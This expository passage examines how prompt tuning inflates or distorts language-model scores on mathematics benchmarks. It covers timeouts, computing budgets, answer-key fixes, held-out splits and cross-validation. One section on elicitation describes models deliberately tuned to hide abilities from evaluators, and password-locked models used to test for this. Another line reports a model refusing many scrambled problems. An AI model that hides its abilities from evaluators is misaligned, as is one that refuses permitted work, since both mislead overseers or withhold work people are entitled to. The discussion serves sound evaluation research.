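Leaving out the failed requests makes SkillOpt look 6.5 points better than the seed prompt, but its gain on the problems that both prompts answered was only 3.8 points. The nine requests that timed out under SkillOpt were for hard problems, and the figures imply that the seed prompt solved at most one of them. Dropping them from SkillOpt's total therefore removes problems that SkillOpt would probably have got wrong.

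Of the gains in the study, GEPA's gain on Qwen is the most likely to reflect better reasoning, since both prompts had just one timeout. Of the 19 extra correct answers, 18 were on the 139 problems the study classes as difficult, and 15 were in intermediate algebra.

However, a request counts as "answered" if it returned a response, even one without an answer. All 250 of DeepSeek's requests with the seed prompt count as answered, including 12 that returned empty responses. Qwen had the same token limit, and hard problems are the most likely to reach it. GEPA's prompt for Qwen also includes an instruction to pick one method and finish quickly, because earlier attempts had run too long. The gain could therefore come from better reasoning, more answers finished in time, or both. Giummarra and colleagues claim that Qwen gave more correct answers, but not that its hidden reasoning improved. Counting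 the cut-off outputs under each prompt would help separate these explanations.

### Methods from a stronger model

A prompt can also raise a score by supplying the mathematics, as GPT-5's prompt did for the weaker GPT-4.1 Mini in DSPy's AIME run. The gain on AIME 2025 came partly from the knowledge of GPT-5 and of the writers whose solutions it had read. The higher score shows what GPT-4.1 Mini can do with this help, which users can provide by including the same prompt. It is weaker evidence of what the model could work out alone.

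How much less depends on whether the notes reminded the solver of something or taught it something new. GEPA's prompt for Qwen, written by Claude Opus 4.8, includes this identity for the distances from any point P to the corners of a triangle with centroid G:

PA² + PB² + PC² = GA² + GB² + GC² + 3PG²

The identity is a standard textbook result, so it may well have been in Qwen's training data. If Qwen can state it when asked without the prompt, the prompt only elicited something the model had already learned. Otherwise, the prompt supplied it. Either way, Qwen must still recognise when the identity applies and carry out the algebra itself.

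The solver could also rewrite its own prompt without access to any solutions. Any gain would then have to come from the solver's own knowledge and the scores on its attempts.

### More computation

Some prompts, such as those that ask for step-by-step reasoning, work by making the solver write more, which uses more computation. We have to let the solver use the same amount of computation with the old prompt to see what the new wording itself contributes.

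Suppose a solver gets a problem right on 40% of its attempts with the seed prompt, using 1,000 tokens per attempt, and on 50% with a new prompt, using 3,000. With the same 3,000 tokens, it could make three attempts with the seed prompt and choose any answer that appears at least twice. If its wrong answers never agree, this gives the right answer 35.2% of the time. Picking one at random when all three answers differ adds another 14.4 percentage points, for a total of 49.6%. The new prompt is therefore about as accurate as three attempts with the seed prompt.

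Whether a gain from extra computation counts as a gain in capability depends on the question being asked. GPT-6 Astra solved more of the Erdős problems with bigger budgets and repeated attempts, but that doesn't mean it had become better at mathematics. A statement about what a model can do is incomplete without its computing budget. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, recommends that evaluators report the reasoning-effort setting next to the score. It adds that the trade-off between effort and cost can be especially pronounced in advanced mathematics.

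In an older dispute, OpenAI reported 32% for its o3-mini model on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI reported 11%. A commenter on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* complained about the threefold ratio. Epoch AI suggests in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that OpenAI may have used more computation, better software around the model, or a different set of problems (180 instead of 290). Any of these could affect the score, and outsiders could not tell how much each contributed.

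With GEPA's MATH-500 prompts, by contrast, the solvers wrote less and scored higher. Qwen's average output fell from about 1,220 tokens to 840, but the prompt was so long that total tokens per answered request, including the input, rose by 63%. The average time per problem still fell from 143 seconds to 99, probably because models process input much faster than they generate output.

### When the answer key changes

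Scores on FrontierMath rose in June 2026 because Epoch AI corrected the benchmark, without any change to the models or the prompts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had warned on 11 May that an AI-assisted review was finding fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the new version, released on 12 June, corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4 and dropped another 12, for a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores were higher across the board and that the models ranked in a similar order.

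This is just what we should expect from fixing an answer key. Suppose that a solver gets a share a of the problems right, and that a share e of the problems, no harder or easier than the rest, have a wrong reference answer. Then

old score = a(1 − e)
corrected score = a
rise = ae

The rise is proportional to a, so strong models gain the most and the gaps between models widen, but their order stays the same. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3. If every error had made a right answer score 0, it would have scored about 50% on the old version. The real difference was presumably smaller, because an error can affect a problem without making a right answer score 0, and models occasionally give the same wrong answer as the key.

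A rise of this kind corrects our estimate of the models, whose mathematical ability did not change between 11 and 12 June. But it could easily mislead someone tuning a prompt at the time. If they scored the seed prompt on the old version and the tuned prompt on the new one, they would see a large gain even if the two prompts were identical. Both prompts have to be scored on the same version, which sometimes requires no new runs. When Epoch AI found a fault in its grader for one Tier 4 problem in January 2026, it regraded the models' existing answers.

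### Why a tuned prompt may be the better measurement

All of this counts against reading a prompt gain as a capability gain, but the seed prompt's score isn't necessarily the right one to report. At least six of the DeepSeek answers marked wrong with the seed prompt were correct. DeepSeek may have learned no mathematics from GEPA's prompt, but its score with that prompt, 90.8%, is the better estimate of the mathematics it can do.

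The general argument is short. Under fixed conditions, no prompt q can have a true accuracy A(q) above the ceiling:

A(q) ≤ s_max for every q

Each prompt's accuracy on new problems is a lower bound on what the model can do, and the highest of these bounds is the most informative. Elicitation is the search for that highest bound. Under-elicitation means stopping the search too early and treating a low score as the model's limit.

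Under-elicitation is a nuisance on a mathematics leaderboard, but it is much more serious when evaluators check whether a model has dangerous abilities, since a poor prompt can make a dangerous model look safe. METR, a research organisation that tests models for such abilities, gives three reasons in its elicitation guidelines (2024) for testing more than a model's out-of-the-box performance. Someone may later modify the model, for example after stealing it. Once many people have access, some will find clever prompts that the evaluators didn't. And a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the evaluation's tasks while keeping the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes that ability harder to hide.

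The possible underestimate is large. The UK government's view, set out in the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, is that elicitation can improve performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. (This covers tools and repeated attempts as well as prompts, so wording alone presumably does less.)

By the same argument, whether to test a model with methods supplied by a stronger model or an expert depends on which users we are worried about. The AI Security Institute points out that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. If the worry is an expert who can write good notes for the model, then a prompt with good notes is the right test, but it would overstate the danger from a novice.

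This case for tuned prompts is persuasive, but it applies only to accuracy on new problems. A score on the tuning problems can exceed s_max by luck alone, and an evaluator who reported such a score would credit the model with an ability that no prompt can bring out.

The other limit is that a lower bound can show that a model is able to do something, but not that it is unable to. When GEPA tried to improve Qwen's one-line prompt for HotpotQA, a set of questions about short passages, it made 1,220 attempts and returned the prompt unchanged. This suggests that there was little room for improvement, but a different optimiser might have found a better prompt. METR recommends that evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and that ideally another team then try.

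### How evaluators keep elicitation off the test

Under METR's guidelines, evaluators do elicitation on a development set, improving the prompt, the tools and sometimes the model itself, and then measure the final score on a separate test set. A companion protocol from METR (2024) also sets a token budget for each test task, which keeps computation from increasing unnoticed.

Evaluators may still fix some failures at test time, depending on the kind. METR calls a failure spurious if it has little to do with ability and the same simple fix would work on practically any task. Evaluators may repair spurious failures during the test or count the run as a success. A real failure, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult concept, has no obvious fix, and evaluators may work on it only with the development set. Other failures fall between these two kinds and involve a trade-off, since a fix that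 helps on one task could do harm on others.

DeepSeek's errors fit this scheme well. The six answers in the wrong format were spurious failures, and the scoring program could have accepted them without a new prompt. METR lists running out of tokens through careful checking as an example of a trade-off, because shorter reasoning might cause mistakes on other problems. Evaluators can decide in advance to repair trade-offs at test time, or to tune against them on the development set and count any that remain as failures. GEPA in effect did the second, so its 90.8% would be a fair score by these rules.

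METR also considers a failure spurious if standard text giving the model a few generally useful facts would fix it, and real if the model needs a separate hint for each task. By this standard, advice to prove a bound and then reach it belongs in an AIME prompt, but the value 41/800 doesn't.

If evaluators can repair failures on the test set, they could stretch "spurious" to cover anything inconvenient, so METR defines the term narrowly. For faults in how the model behaves, an attentive person with no expertise in the subject must be able to spot and correct the failure, and it should recur in the same direction. A missing answer box would qualify, but an arithmetic slip wouldn't. An outside reviewer can also read the transcript of every test run that the evaluators counted as failed, which protects mainly against scores that are too low. To guard against scores that are too high, evaluators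 may change and rerun a suspiciously easy task only if there is a clear bug or if a new human attempt shows that it has become much easier.

A development score far above the test score is a warning sign of overfitting. When this gap appears, METR suggests testing a less heavily tuned version to see whether the tuning is lowering the test score. This check is essential because the gap can be large before any tuning, as it was for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Mitra and Mahmud's experiment.

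Evaluators can also test their elicitation methods. Developers can train a model to act less capable unless the prompt contains a password, and evaluators who don't have the password then run their whole procedure on it. If they can't recover the full score, their methods would probably miss hidden abilities in other models too. METR's guidelines include this as an optional check. METR says the guidelines are informed guesses that it had not yet tried in a full evaluation.

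The AI Security Institute's post asks researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study and avoid data leakage, but doesn't explain how. NAAIMES, which refers readers to the Institute's protocol, is more specific. It recommends that evaluators explore with two to five problems, tune on about 70–80% of the rest, and keep the remaining 20–30% unseen until they compute the final score. NAAIMES calls tuning on the data used for the reported score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

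These proportions are only a rule of thumb, as NAAIMES acknowledges, and they work badly for small mathematics benchmarks. On MATH-500 they would leave 100 to 150 problems for the final score, with a standard error of 4 to 5 points for a solver that gets half of them right. On one year's AIME they would leave six to nine problems, with a standard error of 17 to 20 points, which is larger than almost any gain from prompting on the AIME so far.

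## Comparing systems whose prompts were tuned unequally

A held-out set keeps overfitting from inflating a score, but it doesn't make a comparison between two scores fair. If a developer spends a month on the prompt for one model and an afternoon on the prompt for another, the first model will probably score higher even on new problems, though the two may be equally good at mathematics.

Write s for a system's ceiling, the best true accuracy that any prompt could get from it. Let u be how far the prompt in use falls short of that ceiling, and ℓ the luck in the measured score. Each score is then s − u + ℓ, so for two systems X and Y

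measured gap = (s_X − s_Y) + (u_Y − u_X) + (ℓ_X − ℓ_Y)

Most readers want to know s_X − s_Y. Using held-out problems removes the bias that selection adds to ℓ, but it doesn't address u. Addressing u requires comparable tuning of both prompts.

### Two equal models and twenty prompts

Suppose systems X and Y are equally able. Across sensible prompts, each has a true accuracy of about 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. X's developer tries 20 prompts on 500 problems and reports the best score. Y gets one ordinary prompt. Each score also has a chance error of about 2.2 points, so X's 20 scores have a standard deviation of √(3² + 2.2²) = 3.7 points. By the best-of-k formula, X will score 57% on average and Y will score 50%.

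Of those seven points, 2.5 come from luck and would disappear on new problems. The other 4.5 would remain, because the winning prompt suits X better than an average prompt does. Y would gain just as much from the same search, but nobody ran it for Y.

X will also win almost every time. If all 21 scores are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so Y wins only one comparison in 21. Even if Y were 4 points better than X with every prompt, X would lead by 3 points on average, and on new problems the two would look about equal.

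Running both models with the same prompt may not make the comparison fair if that prompt was chosen for one of them. Suppose it is the best of the 20 prompts tried on X, and a prompt that suits X is no more likely than any other to suit Y. Then Y still averages 50%, and the gap is still seven points.

The same thing happens when researchers compare a new method with a baseline. They debug the method until it works but run the baseline only once with a default prompt, so the method's reported gain includes the effect of the extra effort.

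When a new system is compared with an older published score, the bias can favor either one, since the earlier team may have tuned its prompt heavily or hardly at all. Other test conditions often differ too. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the published AIME 2024 settings for 21 open reasoning models. Output limits range from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and the number of runs ranges from one to 64.

### How far wording and formatting move scores

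For the models of a few years ago, a standard deviation of 3 points between prompts was often too low an estimate. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing, the numbering of options, and whether a colon or a dash follows the word "Answer". They drew ten formats for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and measured the spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, with Llama 2 13B.

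Part of the typical spread in scores between formats is due to chance. If ten formats were equally good, but any two gave different results on a fifth of 1,000 examples, the best and worst scores would still differ by about 3 points. Chance can't explain a spread near 76 points.

These differences were large enough to reverse comparisons between models. When one format put Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B ahead by at least two points, a different format put the other model ahead by at least two points 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant. Sclar and colleagues also found that a format's performance on one model correlated only weakly with its performance on another, so a prompt tuned for one can easily be mediocre for the other.

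Much of this sensitivity may come from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they first used a common method that never reads a written answer. It compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and takes the highest. Gemma 2's accuracy then ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they had a second language model read Gemma's written answers and compare them with the reference, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (They give the new range as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation and 12 templates. It is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

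The ranking of four open models also became steadier. The average rank correlation between pairs of templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means that the order never changes. Sclar and colleagues' main results also rely on comparing the probabilities of options, so this criticism applies to them.

For mathematics, the correction made little difference. The program that scored the MATH problems could already recognise equivalent expressions, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either method. But even when averages are stable, results on individual problems can vary a lot between templates. Human annotators checked GPT-4.1 Mini's answers to 50 MATH problems under all 12 templates, and only 68% of the problems got the same verdict every time.

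Hua and colleagues make a good case that models handle differently worded prompts better than the older scores implied, but unequal tuning can still skew a comparison. If one team revises its prompt until the scoring program can read every answer and the other team doesn't, the first team gains points whether the earlier errors came from the model or from the scoring.

### Reasoning models in 2026

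The models in both studies answered without the long reasoning that newer models are trained to produce. The accuracy of small reasoning models seems fairly stable when only the instructions change. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH-500 with five paraphrases of its instructions, and accuracy changed only modestly. Training with many prompt templates can also help. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a similar model trained this way scored about the same with each template.

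Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, depend much more on the prompt. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on one such model, found that the quality and length of the worked examples could change MATH-500 scores substantially. Longer solutions in the examples generally helped, but the effect differed between models. The developers chose examples that worked well for several models, which is fairer than choosing them to suit only their own. They left the examples out for harder problems, and two rival models, GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did substantially worse without them. The developers acknowledge that results without examples are less informative for those two models.

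Most of the other recent experiments change the problem itself. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) edits questions in ways that should not affect the answer, such as adding typos or rephrasing. The table shows how many percentage points two commercial models lost on six multiple-choice benchmarks, one of them mathematical.

| Type of edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
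| Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Extra characters around the question | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 |

These figures probably overstate the typical loss. Romanou and colleagues took the most harmful edit of each type for each benchmark, so chance inflates the losses somewhat, as it inflates the score of the best of 20 prompts. The models also had to answer with only an option's letter, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

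When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its loss from the most damaging edits fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. A single edit also changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases, although a swap between two closely matched models was enough to count as a change.

Rewording competition problems seems to lower scores by a few points. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), eight models scored 3.3 to 6.4 points lower on paraphrased MATH-500 problems, and OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B fell from 94.0% to 89.1%. However, the paraphrasing may have introduced errors into some problems. GPT-OSS and three other OpenAI models all scored 94% or 95% on the original problems and between 89.1% and 89.7% on the paraphrased ones. We would expect this pattern if about 5% of the paraphrased problems no longer matched their reference answers.

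The same results show that borrowing a published score is risky. Qwen 2.5 7B gets 91.0% on the original problems here, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 77.1% for the instruction-trained version. A new model that scored 85% on MATH-500 would be below the first figure but above the second.

Stronger models appear to be more consistent. *CombEval* (2026) compares counting problems written from a template with natural rewrites of them. Average accuracy was similar on both, but GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a Gemini 3 Flash model solved both versions of a problem less often than their average accuracy would suggest. This shortfall was smaller for the newest and strongest models.

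Which model looks better can depend on how a problem is reworded. *FormInv* (2026) restates theorems in equivalent ways. When the restatement reversed the order of a comparison, Claude Sonnet failed 16.7% of the time and GPT-4o never did. When it expanded a definition, GPT-4o failed 10.0% of the time and Claude 6% to 8%.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) ran a much harsher test in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*. They scrambled the text of AIME problems, for example by reversing the words or writing the letters in a zigzag, and told the models how to undo it. Some open-weight models lost more than half their accuracy on average, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected. Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the problems. A refusal earns no marks, so a prompt that prevented refusals could improve Claude's ranking without making it any better at mathematics.

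None of these experiments varies ordinary instructions for a leading reasoning model on hard mathematics, the case that matters most for current comparisons. The closest evidence is the harmful prompt that GEPA built for GPT-5 Mini. It shows that a reasoning model can still be very sensitive to its prompt, but not how much its scores would differ between two reasonable prompts.

### Prompt hacking on a leaderboard

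There is direct evidence that published scores for embedding models tend to come from favourable prompts. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, which a search program can use to find other texts with similar meanings. Embedding models are not reasoning models and don't write answers, but many of them take a short instruction along with the text. MTEB, a widely used set of benchmarks for these models, lets developers supply their own instructions.

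Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, had three language models write about 40 plausible instructions for each of 11 tasks. They ran six small embedding models with every instruction and compared the results with the published scores. For most of the models, the published scores tended to be above the median across instructions. Some were far too low, especially for the BGE family on tasks such as classifying the sentiment of tweets, probably because BGE's default instruction is to represent a sentence "for searching relevant passages", whatever the task.

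Kostiuk and Enevoldsen use the term "prompt hacking" for reporting only a favourable prompt while staying within a benchmark's rules. They compare it to p-hacking, in which a researcher analyses the same data in several ways and reports the analysis that gives a statistically significant result. In both cases, readers see one result and don't know how many alternatives the researcher tried.

Prompt hacking can happen without any intent to deceive. A developer tries several prompts while building a model, keeps the one that works best, and reports its score. Each step is sensible, but the reported score is the best of several, so it will look too good beside a rival's score from a single prompt.

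However, a score above the median doesn't prove this. Developers may have trained a model with the same instruction they use on the leaderboard, in which case that instruction should beat an outsider's wording even if they never tried another. To tell the two explanations apart, we would have to know how many prompts each developer tested.

The effect on the rankings is also smaller than it first appears. When BGE's large model used its best prompts and the other five models kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. But when Kostiuk and Enevoldsen resampled the tasks and prompts to allow for chance, its average rank improved only from 4.1 to 3.9, and it stayed behind the model it had appeared to overtake. Any of the six models could reach first place if it used its best prompts and the others used their worst. Nobody can choose every model's prompts on a public leaderboard,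 but researchers can when they run all the baselines in their own paper.

### Few-shot results that used many examples

The problem was known before reasoning models existed. GPT-3 became famous in 2020 for few-shot learning, or doing a new task after seeing a handful of solved examples in the prompt. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, pointed out that many such results relied on far more examples, because researchers had used large labelled sets to choose the prompt and then counted only the examples inside it. For instance, the developers of CLIP, an image classifier, described their ImageNet results as using no training examples, but they had tuned the prompts on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, which added about 5 points.

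Perez and colleagues then withheld the extra examples. In their main test, nine models, from small versions of GPT-2 up to the largest GPT-3, completed statements about facts such as a person's place of birth. For each of 41 types of fact, the researchers had about 12 candidate prompts and only five solved examples to use in choosing among them. One selection method was cross-validation, which hides each of the five examples in turn and measures how well the model predicts it from the other four.

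The prompts chosen this way scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones on average. They beat a randomly chosen prompt only slightly more than half the time, and about 27% of the time they were some 13 points worse. Using up to 40 examples didn't clearly help. (The gap of 5 to 7 points is probably a little too large, because the best prompt was the one with the highest score on the same examples that measured it.)

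Perez and colleagues found the same problem with ADAPET, a method that trains a model's weights on 32 examples. Its developers had used additional labelled examples to choose its training settings, and it averaged 77.3 on a collection of language tasks, ahead of the older methods iPET (76.8) and PET (74.1). When Perez and colleagues chose two of those settings using only the 32 examples, ADAPET's average fell to between 73.0 and 73.4, below both older methods. Choosing the settings at random would have given 73.9.

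This is good evidence that ADAPET's lead depended on tuning, but the new comparison isn't entirely equal either. Perez and colleagues reran ADAPET under the stricter rule but used the published scores for the older methods, PET and iPET, whose developers said they had chosen their settings by educated guess. Perez and colleagues doubt that such complicated methods could have been developed without any validation examples. If they are right, PET and iPET would probably score lower under the stricter rule too.

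### Training methods that shrank under one standard test

Something similar happened in mathematical reasoning in 2025, when many papers reported that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, had greatly improved small models. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the trained models and their starting models under one standard procedure, with ten runs on each AIME exam and three on MATH-500. The table shows some of the gains in percentage points.

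| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| Open-RS2 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 2.6 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| FastCuRL | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 7.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 8.3 | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 10.0 | −0.9 | 12.2 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 7.3 | 0.1 | 15.1 |

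The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, including the AIME, but these gains almost entirely disappeared. DeepScaleR's gains held up on both exams. Random sampling gives each AIME difference a standard error of roughly 1.5 to 3 points, so the table can't show whether small gains are real.

LIMR and Oat-Zero improve on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the older benchmark. AIME 2025 is harder, but that alone doesn't explain the difference, because LIMR would have scored about 13% on it instead of 7.8% if it had improved by the same proportion on both exams.

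We can't tell from these results how much of the shrinkage was due to prompts, because the standard procedure also fixed the temperature, the output limit, the software and the hardware. Besides the large effects of the random seed and the temperature, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that a setting called top_p, which rules out the least likely tokens, moved accuracy by up to 8 points. Switching between two evaluation programs made no difference to one model's score and lowered another's from 22.2% to 17.7%, though with only three runs the drop could be chance.

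One study compared three prompt formats: the bare problem, the problem inside the model's chat template (the markers that separate the user's text from the model's), and the template with added instructions for mathematics. Models generally did best with the template and the instructions, and instruction-trained models did consistently worse with the bare problem. But base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better without a template. Using the same prompt format for both the starting model and the trained one can therefore put either at a disadvantage.

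Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued in 2025 that weak baselines of this kind explained many of the reported gains. (Prabhu also worked on the Hochlehnert study.) They examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, most of which reported scores for the starting models well below those from standard evaluations. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly tested. A better answer format, the recommended temperature, a sufficient output limit or a few worked examples could have produced much of the improvement without training.

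*Spurious Rewards*, the most surprising of the seven papers, reported that Qwen2.5-Math 7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards and 28.8 from correct ones. The model's reported starting score was about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. From that higher baseline, the model gains 6 points from random rewards and 13.5 from correct ones.

That subtraction is also an unequal comparison, because the two scores come from different test procedures. The procedure that raised the starting model's score might have raised the trained model's score too, in which case the original gains could be roughly right. Or it might have raised only the starting model's score, if the training had mostly taught the model to give its answers in the expected format. Settling the question would require running both models under the same procedure, with a suitable prompt for each. Chandak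 and colleagues therefore asked researchers to publish their trained weights and the individual outputs behind their scores.

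## Held-out splits and fresh problems

A fair comparison of two prompts also needs problems that nobody used to tune either one. The easiest way to get such problems is to split the benchmark before tuning starts.

### Random splits, splits by year and near-duplicates

A random split shuffles the problems with a recorded random seed and divides them into feedback, validation and test sets. The sets then have roughly the same mix of topics and difficulty, so the gain on the test set is a fair estimate of the gain on similar problems. This suits a varied collection such as MATH-500.

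For a yearly exam, tuning on older exams and testing on a later one is usually better, as DSPy does with the AIME. People want a prompt to work on problems that don't exist yet, and a later exam is the closest test of that. If the exam is newer than the solver's training data, the split also rules out contamination. But some years are harder than others, so we have to run the seed prompt on the same exam and look only at the gain over it.

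Random splits are unreliable when a benchmark contains near-duplicates, such as the same question with different numbers. If one copy is in the feedback set and another is in the test set, a hint written for the first will raise the score on the second. Benchmarks can also overlap with each other. MATH includes old AIME problems, so someone who tunes a prompt on MATH and tests it on an old AIME may use the same problem for both.

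The remedy is to group the near-duplicates and assign each group to a single set. For their research agent, Lumer and colleagues used task labels that identified the article behind each question. They kept each article's questions together and filled the test set first, then the validation set, then the feedback set. Mathematics problems rarely have such labels, so someone has to search for similar wording and decide what counts as a duplicate. For example, two trapezoid problems that differ only in the side lengths are duplicates, but two problems aren't duplicates just because both need the quadratic formula.

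Near-duplicates within the test set also make it look larger than it effectively is. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) describes a competition whose roughly 4,000 test items all came from brain recordings of seven people. Similarly, we may learn little more from 100 test problems made by changing the numbers in ten templates than we would from ten problems.

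### What the optimiser may see of each set

The usual arrangement has three sets, but *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) describes a useful fourth. Kaggle is a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, and its public leaderboard shows participants one overall score on data they can't inspect. A drop in that score warns them that they are overfitting their own validation data. For prompts, the same arrangement would look like this:

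| Set | What the optimiser may see | When |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Problems, outputs, answers and written solutions | At any time |
| Validation | The scores of candidate prompts | After each candidate |
| Second validation | One overall score | Now and then, as a warning |
| Test | Nothing | Once, when the prompt is final |

*Kaggle forecasting competitions* suggests this warning may explain why participants didn't overfit their validation sets much. But few people with only 120 problems can spare any for a fourth set.

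*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, compares the ideal test set to something kept in a vault until the end of the analysis. This is easy to arrange with an automated optimiser, which can read only the files it receives. It is harder with people, who can't forget a test problem once they have read it, so it helps if a colleague holds the test file and runs the final prompt.

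### How a split leaks

The most damaging leak is editing the prompt after reading test failures, which turns the test set into a feedback set. This can happen unintentionally, as when someone opens a few test outputs to check that the scoring program works and notices that the solver keeps forgetting a case. Validation outputs would work just as well for that check.

Choosing the stopping point by test score is a less obvious way to overfit. Suppose an optimiser produces ten equally good prompts in turn, and someone scores each on the test set and reports the highest score. If any two of the prompts give different results on 20% of the problems, the reported score on a 30-problem test will be about nine points too high on average. The test set has been used as a validation set, even though nobody has read the test problems. Rerunning the optimiser after a disappointing test result and reporting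 only the better run inflates the score in the same way.

Separate projects can also overfit to a shared test set. The DSPy tutorial, the GEPA experiments and Mitra and Mahmud's study all test on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Even if each project keeps those problems out of its own prompt refinement, a reader who adopts whichever optimiser did best on that exam, refines it and tests it there again is continuing a search that earlier projects began. If the optimiser is a language model trained after the exam, its training data may also have included the test problems, so its seemingly general advice may suit those problems in particular.

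### Dividing 120 problems

Four years of the AIME provide 120 problems. Suppose that 30 go to the feedback set, which leaves 90 for validation and testing. The optimiser proposes 20 prompts whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the seed prompt is about as good as their average. Any two prompts give different results on 20% of the problems, with half of the variance in each paired difference specific to the candidate. The earlier formulas then give:

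| Validation | Test | Winner's apparent gain in validation | Winner's real gain | Standard error of the gain on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 14.3 points | 2.2 points | 5.3 points |
| 45 | 45 | 10.4 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 60 | 30 | 9.5 | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| 80 | 10 | 8.7 | 3.6 | 14.1 |

Using more of the problems for validation leads to a better prompt but leaves fewer for testing, which makes the estimate of how good it is less precise. Going from the first row to the third adds about one point of real gain and nearly three points of standard error. An equal split is a sensible default, but someone who doesn't need to publish a score should use almost all the problems for validation.

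In every row, the standard error is larger than the real gain. For a 3-point gain to be twice its standard error, the test would need about 890 problems, or 30 years of the AIME. For a 10-point gain, it would need about 80. So 120 problems are enough to detect a large improvement, such as a repaired answer format, but not the small gains that separate most reasonable prompts.

### Cross-validation

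Cross-validation uses a small benchmark more fully by letting every problem serve as a test problem once. With 120 problems and five parts, or folds, it works like this:

1. Divide the problems into five folds of 24, keeping near-duplicates together.
2. Set one fold aside. Run the whole tuning procedure on the other 96 problems, starting from the seed prompt.
3. Score the seed prompt and the tuned prompt on the 24 problems set aside.
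4. Repeat this for each of the other folds and average the five gains.

Under the same assumptions as before, the standard error is about 4.1 points, half that of a single 30-problem test. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because any two tuning runs share 72 of their 96 problems.

Each fold produces a different prompt, so the result describes the tuning procedure rather than any one prompt. A prompt for actual use comes from running the procedure once more on all 120 problems. That leaves no problems to test it on, but the average gain from the folds is a reasonable forecast of how it will do. The method takes five times the computing, or more than eight hours for a run like DSPy's. It also suits only automated optimisers that start afresh each time, because someone who tunes by hand will remember the first fold while working on the second.

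Cross-validation doesn't prevent overfitting from repeated use either. If we look at the average gain, adjust the optimiser and run the folds again, we are tuning on all 120 problems. Dwork and colleagues make the same point about their own experiment, which used the same data to choose variables and then to test the result.

Held-out problems can also be used to choose among candidate prompts. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studies how settings are chosen for ordinary machine-learning models, where too much tuning can fit the settings to the validation data. About 60% of the runs it examined showed no such overtuning. Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times, reduced the problem substantially compared with a single validation set. A finished prompt doesn't need retraining for each fold, as those models do, so the equivalent is to score each candidate on every tuning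 problem that the optimiser didn't read while writing it.

### The reusable holdout

What if people need to consult the same test set many times? Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that answers such requests while giving away very little. For prompts, it would work as follows:

1. Score the new prompt on the tuning problems and on a hidden holdout set.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, report only the tuning score. The algorithm adds random noise to the threshold.
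3. If they differ by more, report the holdout score with random noise added, and take one unit from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

The tuner learns only that the two scores roughly agree, unless the prompt is overfitted. In that case, the noise hides the effect of any single holdout problem, so the tuner can't tell which problems an edit fixed. The idea comes from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics that barely depend on any one person's record.

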